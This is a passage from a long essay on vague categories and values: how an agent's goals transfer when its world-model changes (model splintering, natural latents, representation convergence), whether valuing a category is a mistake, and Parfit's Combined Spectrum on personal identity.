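For the original goal, the agent should go to the right end of the longer corridor, as one would expect. This case is easy because the agent can see the right end in both models. If its goal had been to stand in the second location, the middle of the new corridor would get a utility of 0.503, even when the agent knows exactly where it is. A sharp category in the old model has become a matter of degree in the new one. In Armstrong's terms, this is fuzziness rather than uncertainty, since the agent couldn't settle it by exploring the corridor further.

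De Blanc observes that translating a state into the other model and back nearly recovers it. This holds for the old locations, each of which returns to itself with a probability of at least 0.85. The new middle location does so with a probability of only 0.28, so the translation loses some information.

De Blanc calls the method ad hoc and hopes that others will find better ones. It works only for finite models and takes too much computation for large ones. It doesn't yet cover continuous models, time steps of different lengths, or an agent that gets new sensors. *Approximate Homomorphisms and Convergent Representations in Transducers* (2026), which studies a similar kind of machine, points out that in practice different models learn from slightly different data, so a useful theory has to allow for slightly different interfaces. De Blanc also raises the philosophical concern that it may be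 better not to separate uncertainty about which model is correct from uncertainty about which state the world is in, as the procedure does.

Wentworth's example of strangers suggests that the procedure also can't reliably carry over a value about something that makes no difference to the agent's predictions. Suppose that in both models a distant stranger is either always happy or always unhappy, and that nothing the agent does or observes depends on which. A mapping that swaps the happy and unhappy states then scores exactly as well as one that doesn't.

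### Concepts that split

Armstrong has studied what happens to concepts when a model becomes more detailed, which Armstrong calls "model splintering". In Armstrong's version of the factory example, rubes are red, smooth cubes, and bleggs are blue, furry eggs. Someone who has only ever seen these two kinds of object wants as many rubes as possible. She gets the same total whether she counts the red objects or the smooth ones. Then a red, furry cube arrives. It is a rube if she goes by colour but not if she goes by texture, and her original wish doesn't specify which to use.

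To make this more exact, Armstrong considers extensions of a value to a more detailed model that agree with the old value in every old situation. Far too many extensions meet this condition, including one that counts every red object except a particular new one. Armstrong therefore allows only natural extensions, which have a simple definition in terms of the new model's features. The value splinters if it has no natural extension, or if it has several that disagree. Armstrong admits that this definition is full of caveats. For instance, what counts as simple depends on whether the new model describes a gas by its temperature or by how far its temperature is from normal.

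More detail doesn't always split a concept. If some rubes turn out to be reddish-purple and some bleggs bluish-purple, people can still tell them apart. But Armstrong thinks "honour" became hopelessly confused centuries ago. "Happiness" still works fairly well, but it may split if people become able to modify their brains or run as software.

The rival extensions of "rube" play the same role as the twenty boundaries for "tasteful", except that nobody notices them until someone finds a red, furry cube. A category can be sharp for everything people have ever met and become vague when they meet something new. So people can't draw all their boundaries in advance, because they don't know which features that have always occurred together will later occur separately.

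Armstrong proposes that an AI should become more cautious when its goal splinters, ask people what they want, and by default avoid situations where the goal is ambiguous. Asking isn't enough if people's preference is underdefined, and avoiding ambiguous situations doesn't help the sleeper, because every night is ambiguous now that she knows about the stages of sleep.

### Categories that different minds would share

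Splintering would be less of a problem if good categories usually survived a change of model. Wentworth hopes many do, because they summarise what connects different parts of the world. You can learn a lot about other trees by examining one. If "tree" stands for everything you can learn about one tree from another, then once you know it, you learn nothing more about one tree by examining another. Any learner that wants to predict trees would benefit from this summary, whatever else is in its world-model.

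Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, turn this idea into a theorem. Suppose someone rolls a die of unknown bias a thousand times. The bias has two properties:

- Mediation: for someone who knows the bias, the first 500 rolls say nothing more about the last 500.
- Redundancy: either half of the rolls is enough to estimate the bias closely.

A variable with both properties is a "natural latent". Suppose that Alice and Bob make the same predictions about the rolls, and that each has latent variables that fully explain what the two halves have in common. If Alice's variable is a natural latent, anyone who knows Bob's variables can work out hers, however different his model is. Either half of the rolls reveals Alice's variable, so it is part of what the halves have in common, and Bob's variables contain everything the halves have in common.

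Wentworth and Lorell also prove that Alice has no such guarantee without redundancy. Bob could use either the first 500 rolls themselves or the last 500 as his latent variable, so Alice has the guarantee only if she could work out her variable from either half alone.

Temperature is another of their examples. Any fair-sized chunk of a gas in equilibrium is enough to determine the gas's temperature, and given the temperature, chunks that are far apart are roughly independent. So if quantum physics makes the same predictions about the chunks and explains what they have in common, de Blanc's agent should be able to find temperature in the new theory even though its old atoms are gone.

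The theorem also holds approximately. Carol flips a coin of unknown bias a thousand times, records whether heads or tails came up more often, and then repeats the process with the same coin. The two results nearly always agree unless the coin is close to fair. On average, the second batch leaves only 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the first result, compared with one bit for a fair coin toss. Nearly all of this uncertainty comes from the roughly 6% of coins whose bias is within about 0.03 of one half. Different observers should therefore agree about which coins favour heads, apart from a few borderline ones. That is good enough for predicting coins in general, but not for a decision that depends on a borderline one.

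Natural latents don't always exist, and the theorem assumes that Alice and Bob already agree on how to divide the world into parts. Sam Eisenstat's related theory, "condensation", also needs some initial agreement. Demski's *Condensation and relevance* (2026) explains that both theories assume the agents share a few variables, such as the readings of scientific instruments, and are meant to show that the agents will then share more abstract concepts too.

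Demski's *Condensation* (2025) describes Eisenstat's theory in terms of an information desk. Visitors ask several questions at once, and the clerk fetches every notebook tagged with any of them. To keep the pile small, the organiser should put shared material in its own notebook. Differential equations, for example, are useful for questions about both fluids and populations. Eisenstat proved that two people who organise the same data almost perfectly in this sense will have concepts that roughly correspond. But Demski notes that almost perfect organisation isn't always possible, that the theory doesn't account for how much computation is needed, and that its assumptions about how clerks fetch notebooks are hard to justify except by their results.

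The theory works well for clusters. Gillen and Chiang (2026), in *A summary of Condensation and its relation to natural latents*, explain that concepts are more likely to be shared when a few observations are enough to determine them, as one point is often enough to estimate the centre of its cluster. Eisenstat's *Research directions in condensation* (2026) describes a contrasting case, in which a quantity goes up or down at random at every step. One can summarise its path by recording its value at a few moments and filling in the rest later, but no moments are better than others. Two people who choose different moments will have variables that don't match one to one, and each will need a few of their own variables to work out one of the other's.

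Trees are more like a cluster, whereas nights of sleep vary continuously from restful to unrestful. So these theories give some reason to expect a very different mind to have the category "tree", but less reason to expect it to have "restful".

### Whether a log is a tree

Wentworth has defended natural categories against critics with a thought experiment. Suppose a group of people split off from the rest of humanity so long ago that they share no culture with us and have their own language. If they live among trees, Wentworth thinks they will have a word with roughly the same meaning as "tree". Babies can learn such words from a handful of examples, which would be far too few if they didn't already group trees together.

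One critic asked whether an acorn is a tree, then asked the same about an acorn that has sprouted in a plastic bag, a dead tree on the ground, and a log with its bark stripped off. Some cultures probably disagree with ours about several of these, and one person may give different answers in different contexts. On this view, "tree" has no one true definition, so an AI that looked for one would run into trouble.

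Wentworth replied that a category can be precise without having a sharp boundary. A statistician can describe a cluster exactly, with a mean of 3.55 and a variance of 2.08, even if it's unclear whether some points at the edge belong to it. Similarly, "tree" can refer to an exact pattern in the world that doesn't settle whether a log is a tree. Wentworth accepts that the same is true of values, and that there shouldn't always be an unambiguous answer to what a person wants.

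The critic objected that this assumes a single concept that logs partly fit. Someone who calls logs trees on one occasion and not on another may be using two related concepts. Wentworth answered that people can make better predictions with a single concept, because it lets them learn about saplings by examining logs. The critic also doubted that there is only one way to match a person's few examples to a pattern in the world. Wentworth agreed that different learning methods will produce somewhat different categories when data is limited, but expects many of them to converge, since they all learn from the same universe.

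Wentworth seems right that people can share a category, and recognise it in a new world-model, without agreeing on the borderline cases. But a utility function has to rank those cases too. Suppose a landowner wants as many trees as possible, and a storm has blown down an oak that still has a few green shoots. She can leave it, or clear it away and plant a sapling. Even if she knew the exact pattern that "tree" refers to, she would know only how well the fallen oak fits it, not how much the oak should count. To rank the two options, she would still have to choose a boundary or a scale of degrees, as the flat-hunter did.

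### Whether different learners form the same categories

Recent evidence about shared categories comes mostly from neural networks. In 2024 Huh and colleagues proposed the "Platonic Representation Hypothesis", which holds that as networks become more capable, their internal representations of the world become more alike, even if some learn from images and others from text. According to *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026), there is still no consensus on what these representations are converging to.

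Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, found that part of the apparent trend came from how researchers measured it. Several common measures give larger networks higher similarity scores even when the representations are unrelated. Researchers also often compare every layer of one network with every layer of another and report the best match, which is more likely to be high by chance when the networks have many layers. To correct for both effects, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the items so that they no longer corresponded, and measured how high the scores still were. After this correction, the trend in overall similarity largely disappeared. The networks' representations still matched in which items were close neighbours, but not in how far apart those neighbours were.

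You, Jang and colleagues (2026) argue in *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* that the agreement isn't only local. They linked all the items in each network's representation so that the total length of the links was as short as possible, and found that more capable networks had more links in common. But the agreement was much weaker when they also required the links to have similar lengths.

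If categories such as "tree" follow the same pattern, two learners might agree that a log is more like a tree than a teacup is, but disagree about how similar the log is to a tree. A boundary at a fixed distance from a typical tree would then fall in a different place for each learner.

A comparison of language models with people supports the same conclusion. Shani, Soffer and colleagues (2025), in *From Tokens to Thoughts*, used 1,049 items in 34 categories from classic psychology experiments, including McCloskey and Glucksberg's. They clustered the items using the internal representations of more than 40 language models and compared the clusters with the human categories. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is a perfect match, the models scored about 0.55 on average at their best layer. But for most models, the correlation with people's ratings of how typical each item is was below 0.2.

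Hampton found that typicality is also the best predictor of people's answers about borderline items. So a model could learn where the clear cases are and still predict poorly what people would say about a log. The typicality result may understate what models have learned, since it comes from representations of words without context. Shani and colleagues also couldn't test the leading commercial models, because they needed access to the models' internal representations.

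Even models with similar representations may use them differently. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) reports a similarity of 0.875 between language models' representations before they reach a decision, but only 0.274 afterwards. Gröger and colleagues found that the similarity measure used here gives inflated scores, so the drop is more informative than either number.

It is also unclear how much this shows about natural categories. The networks learned largely from text and photographs that people had produced, so they may have picked up human categories rather than finding the same ones independently. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) argues that similar internal structure isn't enough to establish what a representation is about. Two networks might group the same photographs together because both have learned to recognise trees, or because both recognise the green backgrounds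 that usually come with them. The difference would matter to a landowner who relied on either network to count her trees.

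## Whether valuing a category is a mistake

The landowner who wants as many trees as possible has to decide how much a fallen oak counts. A critic might say that she was already wrong to want trees as such. The critic could have at least three mistakes in mind.

The label charge is that she might care about the word "tree" itself. She would then be delighted if the county's surveyors decided to count large shrubs as trees, even though nothing on her land had changed.

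The threshold charge is that she might care about a threshold in something that varies by degree. Suppose the surveyors count a plant as a tree once it is five metres tall. If she cares a lot whether a sapling measures 4.99 or 5.00 metres, but not whether it measures two or four, then a difference of one centimetre matters more to her than a difference of two metres.

Or she might have lost sight of why she wanted trees. Perhaps she began planting them to hold the soil on a steep slope. If shrubs turn out to hold it better and she keeps planting trees, the purpose charge applies to her.

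The label charge is the best candidate for a conceptual mistake because it is the only one about her confusing words with things. The threshold charge is about what deserves to matter, and the purpose charge is about whether she is advancing her own goals.

### Caring about the model instead of the world

Davis makes a version of the label charge in *Unnatural Categories Are Optimized for Deception*. An agent's utility function may depend on how well its model predicts certain facts about the world, as it does for the engineer who wants the smallest error in the sorting factory. Davis contrasts this with a utility function defined over features of the model itself, such as where its boundary for "blegg" lies.

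Davis imagines an opponent who assigns a gerrymandered boundary enough utility to outweigh the worse predictions it leads to. Davis doesn't call this impossible, but asks where such a utility function would come from. Any behaviour fits some utility function, so "it's in my utility function" explains nothing. To learn what an agent values, we have to see what it brings about in a range of circumstances.

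A gambling game illustrates the method. A switch starts off, and at midnight someone tosses a coin. If it lands tails, the game ends. If it lands heads, an AI gets $100 when the switch is off, or $110 when the switch is on unless a die lands on six. Suppose the AI pays a dollar before midnight to turn the switch on, and another dollar after heads to turn it off again. It has paid two dollars to leave the switch where it was, so it isn't consistently pursuing money. Perhaps it likes switches to be off after midnight. If so, it should also turn them off on nights when there is no game. If it doesn't, it is more likely to be pursuing money with a bias towards guaranteed prizes.

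Davis then considers what someone could gain from a gerrymandered boundary. Suppose the engineer secretly owns part of the firm that supplies the objects, and the factory pays that firm $2 for each object the system labels a blegg and $1 for each rube. The firm earns an average of $1.44 per object with the compact categories and about $1.56 with the gerrymandered ones, but the gerrymandered ones make the factory's predictions less accurate. The engineer's stake in the firm explains the odd boundary, but the boundary is a way to cheat the factory.

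According to Davis, announcing a new definition makes little difference. Suppose a dealer delivers 40 gold bars and 40 silver bars with a receipt for 60 gold and 20 silver. In one version, he is lying, and the buyer knows that a third of the bars that dealers call gold are silver. In the other, the dealer uses "gold bar" to include silver bars with odd serial numbers, and the buyer knows this. The receipt, the metal and the buyer's expectations are the same in both versions. Davis concludes that adopting a less accurate category is functionally the same as reserving the right to lie at a certain rate.

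This seems slightly too strong. If the receipt listed serial numbers, a buyer who knew the definition could work out which bars were silver, but he couldn't do that with random lies. He also isn't deceived in the ordinary sense. Still, he knows less than he would from a plain receipt, and it is hard to see why a dealer would want that except to profit from it.

People can also use a category to deceive themselves. Davis's example is someone who badly wants to be funny and isn't. "Funny" is a fuzzy word, and people have different senses of humour, so she may think she is free to redefine it to cover her own jokes. But she wanted the quality that people already call "funny", not just the word. If the new definition cheers her up, that is only because she still associates the word with its old meaning. Redefining it may also stop her from improving, because if her jokes already count as funny,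 she has no reason to look for faults such as poor timing, practise in front of a mirror or study great comedians.

The mistake is to settle for having the word "funny" apply, which is tempting because the word is vague. Davis's argument assumes that being funny is a sensible thing to want, although "funny" is about as vague as "tasteful", so it gives no reason to stop wanting a tasteful flat. The flat-hunter wants the flat to be tasteful, not merely for her model of the world to classify it that way. We could check this by offering to redefine "tasteful" so that it covers her present flat. If she keeps looking for another one, she doesn't have the kind of utility function that Davis criticises.

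Words are also part of the world, which complicates the argument. Davis discusses a worker on the sorting line who is promoted to "Vice President of Sorting", with the same pay, authority and tasks as before. The title is misleading as information about the job, because people who hear it will expect her to manage others. But the title is also a feature of the job, since the words on her business card come with it, and as a feature it can't mislead anyone any more than the colour of a blegg can.

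Someone could value the words on the card in themselves, but people usually want a title like this to impress others, which works only if those others take it in the usual sense. Parents who name a daughter after her grandmother also care which word people use for her, but they aren't deceiving anyone. A personal name doesn't sort things into kinds, so they lose no accuracy by choosing it.

### Graded desires behind vague words

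Chappell's blog post *Do we have Vague Projects?* is closer to the threshold charge. Chappell recommends a check for anyone inclined to describe a project with a vague word. Is that the fundamental description of what she wants, or a convenient way to talk about a graded desire for something that underlies the word? Chappell finds it hard to imagine a case in which the second answer isn't clearly better, and goes through several examples:

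- **Baldness.** No sane person's fundamental desire is to stay outside the extension of the English word "bald". A man who dreads going bald more plausibly wants people not to think worse of his looks. Their judgments come in degrees, and a receding hairline may earn a milder one than a large bald patch.
- **The book.** An author doesn't aim at some vague level of sufficient quality. Every improvement is desirable, and so is every reduction in the time it takes. A cynic might want a book just good enough to earn him a promotion, but then he wants the promotion, which Chappell regards as even more clearly not vague.
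- **The restful night.** The sleeper wants a more restful night rather than a less restful one. Losing some minutes may affect how she feels the next day more than losing others, and she can't know in advance which ones these are.
- **The cairn.** The shepherd, whom Elson took from an example by Richard Tuck, wants a cairn to guide him in the hills. A given pile of stones will either do that or fail to, for instance because it is so small that he overlooks it. Whether it counts as a "cairn" doesn't matter.

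If this is right, the sleeper can reject the argument for staying up all night without saying anything about the boundary of "restful". Elson replies to such arguments that some minute makes the difference between a restful night and an unrestful one. Chappell replies that a minute can affect what the sleeper wants even if it doesn't affect whether "restful" applies.

Chappell's examples of the sleeper and the ordinary author replace a threshold with a gradual scale, but those of the cynic and the shepherd replace a vague threshold with a sharper one. The cynic either gets the promotion or doesn't, and the pile either guides the shepherd or doesn't. Elson classifies the desire for a cairn as binary, which seems right even if the word "cairn" isn't essential.

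The shepherd's reasons for adding stones may still come in degrees, because he can't be sure whether he will notice a given pile in fog. Suppose he would notice ten stones 60% of the time and fifteen stones 90% of the time. If finding his way is worth 200 units, as the cairn was in Elson's precise version, each of the last five stones is worth 12 units on average. The television he misses by adding each one is worth only 4 units.

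The way people use "good enough" also gives Chappell some support. In *Acting and satisficing*, Tenenbaum discusses someone who accepts $150,000 for her house although she could probably get more by waiting, which seems reasonable. But if a buyer made her two written offers, of $150,000 and $160,000, it would be irrational to take the lower one, other things being equal. So she doesn't stop caring about money at $150,000. More plausibly, she accepts because waiting would take time and worry her.

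Tenenbaum nevertheless thinks nearly all our ends are indeterminate. Someone who sets out to bake a cake hasn't settled exactly what would count as an edible cake or how long the baking should take. Mary, who wants to run a marathon, has settled neither the year nor her finishing time. Chappell could say that Mary would prefer an earlier race or a faster time. But her wish to run a marathon isn't a preference for running further. If she gives up one kilometre from the end, her wish isn't almost satisfied, and running three extra kilometres wouldn't satisfy it better.

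Chappell allows one possible exception. A child about to take her first flight might want to be inside one of the big white clouds she has admired from the ground. She cares about clouds, not water droplets, and it may be vague whether the plane was ever fully inside one. Chappell treats this desire as whimsical and asks whether there are other plausible examples.

The case of the child in the cloud may not be unusual, because people look forward to many things of this kind. Elson gives the example of wanting to go to Churchill, Manitoba, to see the polar bears. This differs from preferring to see larger mammals over smaller ones, which would rank an elephant above a polar bear and a polar bear above a Scottish wildcat. If the traveller saw only a cross between a polar bear and a grizzly, it might be unclear whether she had got her wish, but it is hard to see what conceptual mistake she has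 made.

### Changing only the label

There is a simple test for the label charge: hold every underlying fact fixed, change only the label, and ask whether the preference changes.

Suppose English speakers called a night "restful" only if it included at least eight hours of sleep. The sleeper's seven-hour nights would not be called restful, but she would sleep just as well and feel just as good at breakfast. If she doesn't mind the change in wording, she passes the test. The child in the cloud probably passes too, because she would be just as happy inside it if meteorologists called it something else.

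The man who dreads baldness is a harder case, because other people's reactions must also stay fixed. He might be relieved if his friends stopped calling him bald, but they would then be treating him differently. A fair test compares two communities where people see the same head and think equally well of it, but only one community's word for baldness applies to him. If he prefers the one where it doesn't, he cares about the label.

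People can also want to change a label because of its effects. Davis points out that animal-rights advocates have a reason to want "meat" to cover plant-based substitutes, because diners who don't specify what they want would then eat fewer animals. Davis grants that broadening the word might be right if it prevented enormous suffering, although it would make the word less informative. The advocates pass the test if they would stop caring what the word covers once the number of animals suffering was held fixed.

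Most people would probably pass in most cases, so the charge that they value only a label is rarely fair. But someone who passes may still value the category. If English speakers began to call cats "dogs", a person who wanted a dog would still want a dog. The sleeper could value restfulness for its own sake without caring what anyone calls it. To test for that, we would have to change whether the night was restful while holding all the underlying facts fixed, which is impossible if those facts determine whether it was restful.

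In borderline cases, it is harder to distinguish valuing a category from valuing its label. Dougherty (2013), in *Vague Value*, describes someone who feels torn about whether to call a reddish-orange patch red, then accepts that the conventions of English don't settle it. Dougherty thinks she should stop worrying, because she knows what the patch looks like and how she may describe it. If "restful" works the same way, a sleeper who knows everything about her borderline night has nothing left to find out. If she still wants to know whether it was really restful, she seems to be asking about a word.

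An epistemic theorist would say there is an answer, but she can't know it. But Dougherty notes that on the philosopher Timothy Williamson's version of this view, if people had used a word slightly differently, its boundary would have been slightly different. Many properties are very similar to the one that "restful" picks out, and the word picks out that one only because of how people happen to talk. It would be strange to care deeply about having that property and not at all about having one of the others.

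This argument doesn't work for every word. Dougherty explains that the boundary of a natural kind, such as "orangutan", may depend on how the world is divided up and not only on how people speak. Someone who wonders whether an unusual ape is an orangutan would then be wondering about biology. Some philosophers think moral categories are also part of the structure of the world, but probably nobody thinks this about restful nights.

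Learning how a word is used also doesn't always solve the problem. Dougherty imagines someone who must decide whether to destroy a nineteen-week embryo, and who learns that the conventions for "permissible" don't settle whether the word applies to destroying it. She should still be troubled, because she has to decide what to do. Similarly, though with less at stake, the flat-hunter may accept that English leaves open whether flat 50 is tasteful, but she still has to decide whether to rent it.

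The label test can't be used to check the threshold charge, because that charge, like Pummer's objection to hypersensitivity, is about small changes in the facts. Dougherty applies the same thought to morality. If breaking someone's toe is permissible only when it gives her some exact minimum of pleasure, one millisecond less pleasure would make the act wrong. Dougherty concludes that, on the epistemic view, the difference between permissible and wrong acts may matter less than people think. Theodore Sider, whom Dougherty quotes, makes a similar argument about vague words in general.

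This is a good objection to the view that a barely restful night is far better than one that just misses being restful, but not to the view that a clearly restful night is far better than a clearly unrestful one, because those nights also differ a great deal in other ways.

To test the purpose charge, we need a case in which something outside the category serves the category's purpose better. If a painted post would guide the shepherd better than a cairn and take less work, he should put up a post. He might still prefer a cairn because he likes building them, but then he has another purpose.

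Davis gives the example of two people feeding ducks in a park where an inventor is testing lifelike robot ducks. If they only want to watch, they can reasonably call the robots ducks too. If they want to feed hungry animals, they need to tell the robots from the real ducks, because the robots store the bread and dump it later. Someone who began by watching and now wants to feed hungry animals would make a mistake if she kept the broader category.

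### Goods that depend on a category

One reply to all three charges is that some good things wouldn't exist without categories. Suppose a sprinter wins a championship by a thousandth of a second. Running that much faster is worth almost nothing to her in itself, but winning the title may be worth years of training. She would rather win in a slow time than lose in a fast one, so she doesn't just want to run faster.

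She can pass the label test, because she might not mind being called "first finisher" instead of "champion" if the ceremony and her place in the records stayed the same. She would mind if the officials gave the title to someone else, but that would change more than a word. The threshold charge also fails, because the rules attach something valuable to a tiny difference in time. The cynical author's promotion is a similar good, so in his case Chappell replaces one category with another.

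Valuing a category can still be a mistake when membership in it no longer serves the purpose for which the person valued it. A championship title can lose what made it worth having, for instance if every serious rival stays away. Someone who wanted a promotion for the authority and the more interesting work would be making a mistake if she were content with a vice president title that brought neither.

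Marriage shows how much the "underlying facts" have to include. Suppose a couple learns after twenty years that the official at their wedding had no authority to marry them. Many couples would want to put this right, even if they had no money or legal rights to gain. They want to have made a certain commitment in a certain way, not just to be called "married".

Davis discusses two physically identical steaks, one from a cow and the other from a machine. Davis thinks that a modern shopper would have no reason to care which was which, but that members of a society that attached ritual importance to killing one's own meal might. They would care about the steaks' history, which is as much a fact as their chemistry. If we ran the label test holding only present physical facts fixed, we would wrongly conclude that these people, and the married couple, cared about a word. Derek Parfit's work on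 personal identity raises a related question about which facts matter when a person survives.

The boundaries in these examples are mostly sharp, but promises are often vague. Dougherty considers a promise to meet someone at a restaurant at seven. You may have to take a taxi to keep it, but there doesn't seem to be an exact number of cents that you must be willing to spend. It may also be unclear whether you have kept the promise if you arrive at 7:02.

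A graded desire to be less late explains why 7:02 is better than 7:30. It doesn't explain why you should go at all, if you would have been free to stay home without the promise. So it matters that you made a promise, even though promises have vague limits. The objection about thresholds is therefore only partly right. It would be a mistake to care enormously about whether 7:02 counts as keeping the promise, but not to care that you promised.

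Sometimes people are right to care whether a word applies. Dougherty points out that if what we may do depends on a law or another text, any vagueness in its words carries over to what we may do. Suppose a lease forbids tenants to keep vehicles in the courtyard. A tenant with a large electric scooter has good reason to care whether it is a "vehicle", because if it is, the landlord can make her remove it. The landlord has made something she cares about depend on the word, so she isn't confusing words with things.

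### Graded desires that are still vague

Another reply is that Chappell's graded descriptions contain vague words themselves. Chappell says there is nothing vague about what the man who fears baldness wants, since people either appraise him negatively or they don't. But suppose a colleague glances at his hairline and briefly thinks he looks older. Whether this is a negative appraisal may be no clearer than whether he is bald.

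Chappell could repeat the move and say that the man wants milder appraisals rather than harsher ones. But "harsher" has borderline cases too, for instance when one colleague is amused and another feels faintly sorry for him. Perhaps this eventually reaches something exact, such as the intensity of a feeling, but it is far from obvious that feelings have exact intensities, or that what people care about can always be reduced to them.

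The reply doesn't revive the label charge, since a man who fears harsh judgments isn't worried about the word "harsh". The threshold charge no longer applies, because he has no threshold. But the reply undermines Chappell's contrast between vague desires and merely graded ones, because a desire can be both vague and graded.

This is easiest to see when one word covers several dimensions. Suppose the sleeper can have eight hours of sleep with four interruptions or seven hours with one. If each interruption is as bad as losing 15 minutes of sleep, the first night is equivalent to seven hours of unbroken sleep and the second to six hours and 45 minutes, so the first is more restful. If each interruption is as bad as losing 25 minutes, the first night is equivalent to six hours and 20 minutes and the second to six hours and 35 minutes, so the second is more restful. The nights are equally restful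 at exactly 20 minutes. If the meaning of "restful" doesn't settle whether an interruption is worse than losing 20 minutes of sleep, her graded desire for a more restful night doesn't rank the two.

Chappell accepts that an author may be unable to trade off quality against time exactly, but points out that this doesn't make either good vague. That is true of quality and time, but the sleeper lacks an exact trade-off within a single desire, because rest has more than one dimension. A missing trade-off between two goods also prevents a complete ordering, whether or not we call it vagueness. Tenenbaum mentions that our attitudes may not determine an exact trade-off between profit and convenience when we sell a house. Elson's self-torturer has only graded desires, for more money and less pain, and it is still vague where he should stop.

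The sleeper could take Chappell's advice, avoid the objections about labels and thresholds, and still lack a utility function. Giving up the threshold removes the conflict over small steps, but it doesn't settle how to weigh hours of sleep against interruptions.

The purpose charge applies to graded desires too. If she wanted more sleep to feel better, and then found that a ninth hour made her feel worse, she would be making a mistake to keep wanting more.

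### What would replace the categories

Even if everyone who valued categories were confused about labels, people might still need categories. Readers discussed this in the comments on *Blegg Mode*, an earlier story by Davis set in the sorting factory. One commenter gave a sorting rule that doesn't mention categories: an object goes in bin A if, given the features you can observe, putting it there has higher expected utility than putting it in bin B. On this view, categories are "at best helpful heuristics".

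Davis agreed, but had imagined some deep philosophy about how agents with limited computing power should construct the best heuristics. To apply the rule, a worker still has to predict which metal an object contains, and the categories make that much easier. She may be unable to do her job without them even if she believes they have no value in themselves.

The commenter also suggested giving objects points for being blue, egg-shaped or furry, and sorting them by whether their total passes a threshold. Davis replied that this would make sense in a factory where the objects were spread much more evenly, with many close to any boundary. Nights of sleep are spread in much the same way, so a score might be more useful to the sleeper than the word "restful", if she could work out how many points to give for each hour and each interruption.

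In the factory, the value of the metals helps determine the points, but the sleeper has nothing comparable. To decide how many minutes of sleep an interruption is worth, she would probably imagine several nights and compare how restful they would be.

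## Personal survival as a test case

With a good enough scoring system, the sleeper could probably give up the category "restful" without much regret, but few people would give up the category "me" so easily. A patient facing a dangerous operation hopes that the person who wakes up will be him, and he seems to care about this for its own sake. The philosopher Derek Parfit argued that this category has borderline cases too, and that people have no reason to care about it for its own sake.

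### The Combined Spectrum

Parfit (1984), in *Reasons and Persons*, imagines himself as the patient in a row of possible operations, which he calls the Combined Spectrum:

- At the near end, the surgeons do nothing.
- In the next case, they replace a few cells in the patient's brain and body with slightly different ones. The person who wakes up has lost a few of the patient's memories and has a few apparent memories of the life of Greta Garbo, the film star. Unlike the patient, he enjoys acting, and his eyes are more like hers.
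- In each later case, the surgeons replace a few more cells, and the person who wakes up is a little less like the patient and a little more like Garbo at thirty.
- Near the far end, she is like Garbo in almost every way but still has a few of the patient's cells, habits and memories.
- At the far end, scientists destroy the patient's brain and body and build a copy of Garbo out of new matter.

The patient clearly survives at the near end of the row and clearly doesn't at the far end. In the middle it is hard to say, and neighbouring cases differ by only a few cells and one small psychological change. The row is therefore a sorites series for "the person who wakes up is the patient".

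Parfit built the Combined Spectrum from two simpler series of operations, and one might say that the patient survives every operation in both. In the first, a surgeon gradually gives him Napoleon's memories and character, but he keeps his brain. In the second, surgeons replace a growing share of his cells with exact duplicates, so his memories and character stay the same. At the far end of the Combined Spectrum, he has kept neither his body nor his psychology, so nobody can say that he survives.

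So either there is a sharp borderline somewhere in the row, or in some cases "Will it be me?" has no yes-or-no answer. Parfit finds a sharp borderline very hard to believe in, because a few cells and one small psychological change would make the difference between life and death. Nobody could discover where it was, either. If surgeons carried out the operations, someone along the row would be the first to deny being the patient, but that wouldn't show where the borderline was, because people can be wrong about who they are.

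A soul could explain a sharp borderline if it were always either wholly present or wholly absent. Parfit grants that people might have had such souls. If they did, replacing some critical group of cells should transform a person's whole psychology at once. The evidence suggests instead that psychology depends on the brain and that psychological connections can hold to any degree.

An epistemic theorist could object that "heap" also has a hidden boundary at a single grain. But if that boundary depends on how people happen to use the word, as Williamson thinks, a similar boundary for "same person" wouldn't mark the deep difference the patient believes there is between waking up and dying.

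### Empty questions

Parfit concludes that "Will it be me?" is an empty question in the middle cases. He means that the possible answers only describe one outcome in different ways, so the patient can know exactly what will happen without having an answer. He compares this to a case in which a club stops meeting and, some years later, a few of its members start one with the same name and rules. If the old rules didn't say how to revive the club, nothing settles whether this is the same club or a new one just like it. This isn't mysterious, because everyone can know who met, when, and under what rules.

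Parfit thinks people are like clubs in this respect, because he is what he calls a reductionist. On this view, a person's existence just consists in the existence of a brain and body and a series of related physical and mental events. Being the same person over time just consists in physical and psychological continuity. Once the patient knows how many cells the surgeons will replace, and which memories and character traits will remain, he has nothing more to find out.

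Some hard questions are not empty. Parfit's 1995 essay *The Unimportance of Identity* discusses an insect or an alien that wriggles after an injury. Even if we knew everything about its behaviour and nervous system, there would still be two different possibilities: it is in great pain, or it feels nothing. By contrast, someone who always gets seasick on the Channel crossing already knows how she will feel. If she asks whether the feeling counts as "pain", she is asking about a word. Parfit thinks the patient's question is like hers.

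Critics have found the idea of an empty question unclear. *Parfitian or Buddhist Reductionism?*, which defends a more radical form of reductionism, points out that Parfit seems to mean both that neither answer is true and that the difference between the answers is merely verbal. Henry Pollock objects in *Death by Redescription* (2022) that Parfit never explains how emptiness is related to vagueness, which philosophers usually take to be the source of indeterminacy in sorites puzzles.

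Henry Pollock tries to fill this gap with Sider's notion of a nonsubstantive question. Roughly, a question is nonsubstantive if a word in it has several candidate meanings that give different answers, and none of them fits the structure of the world better than the others. Pollock argues that Parfit's reasoning then supports the more radical conclusion that whether a person survives is always an empty question, even in ordinary cases.

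Parfit argues in a 1995 essay that the question of whether someone is still the same person nearly always has an answer in real life. But he adds that someone who already knew the physical and psychological facts would learn only about language from the answer. If so, the question can be empty even when it isn't vague. We could decide, for example, that a repaired stereo is the same stereo whenever the new parts cost less than half its original price. That would give the question a precise answer without making it more interesting. In the same way, a more precise definition of "same person" would remove the vagueness but leave the question empty.

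### What matters if identity doesn't

If the question is empty, the patient needs something else to care about. Parfit gives this argument:

- Personal identity just consists in certain other facts.
- If one fact just consists in others, only those other facts can matter in themselves.
- So personal identity doesn't matter in itself.

Parfit holds that psychological connectedness and continuity are most of what matters in survival. Two stages of a life are connected if they are directly linked, for example by a memory of an earlier experience or an intention later carried out. They are continuous if an overlapping chain of strong connections joins them. A woman of eighty may have few direct links to herself at five, but she is continuous with that child through the years in between.

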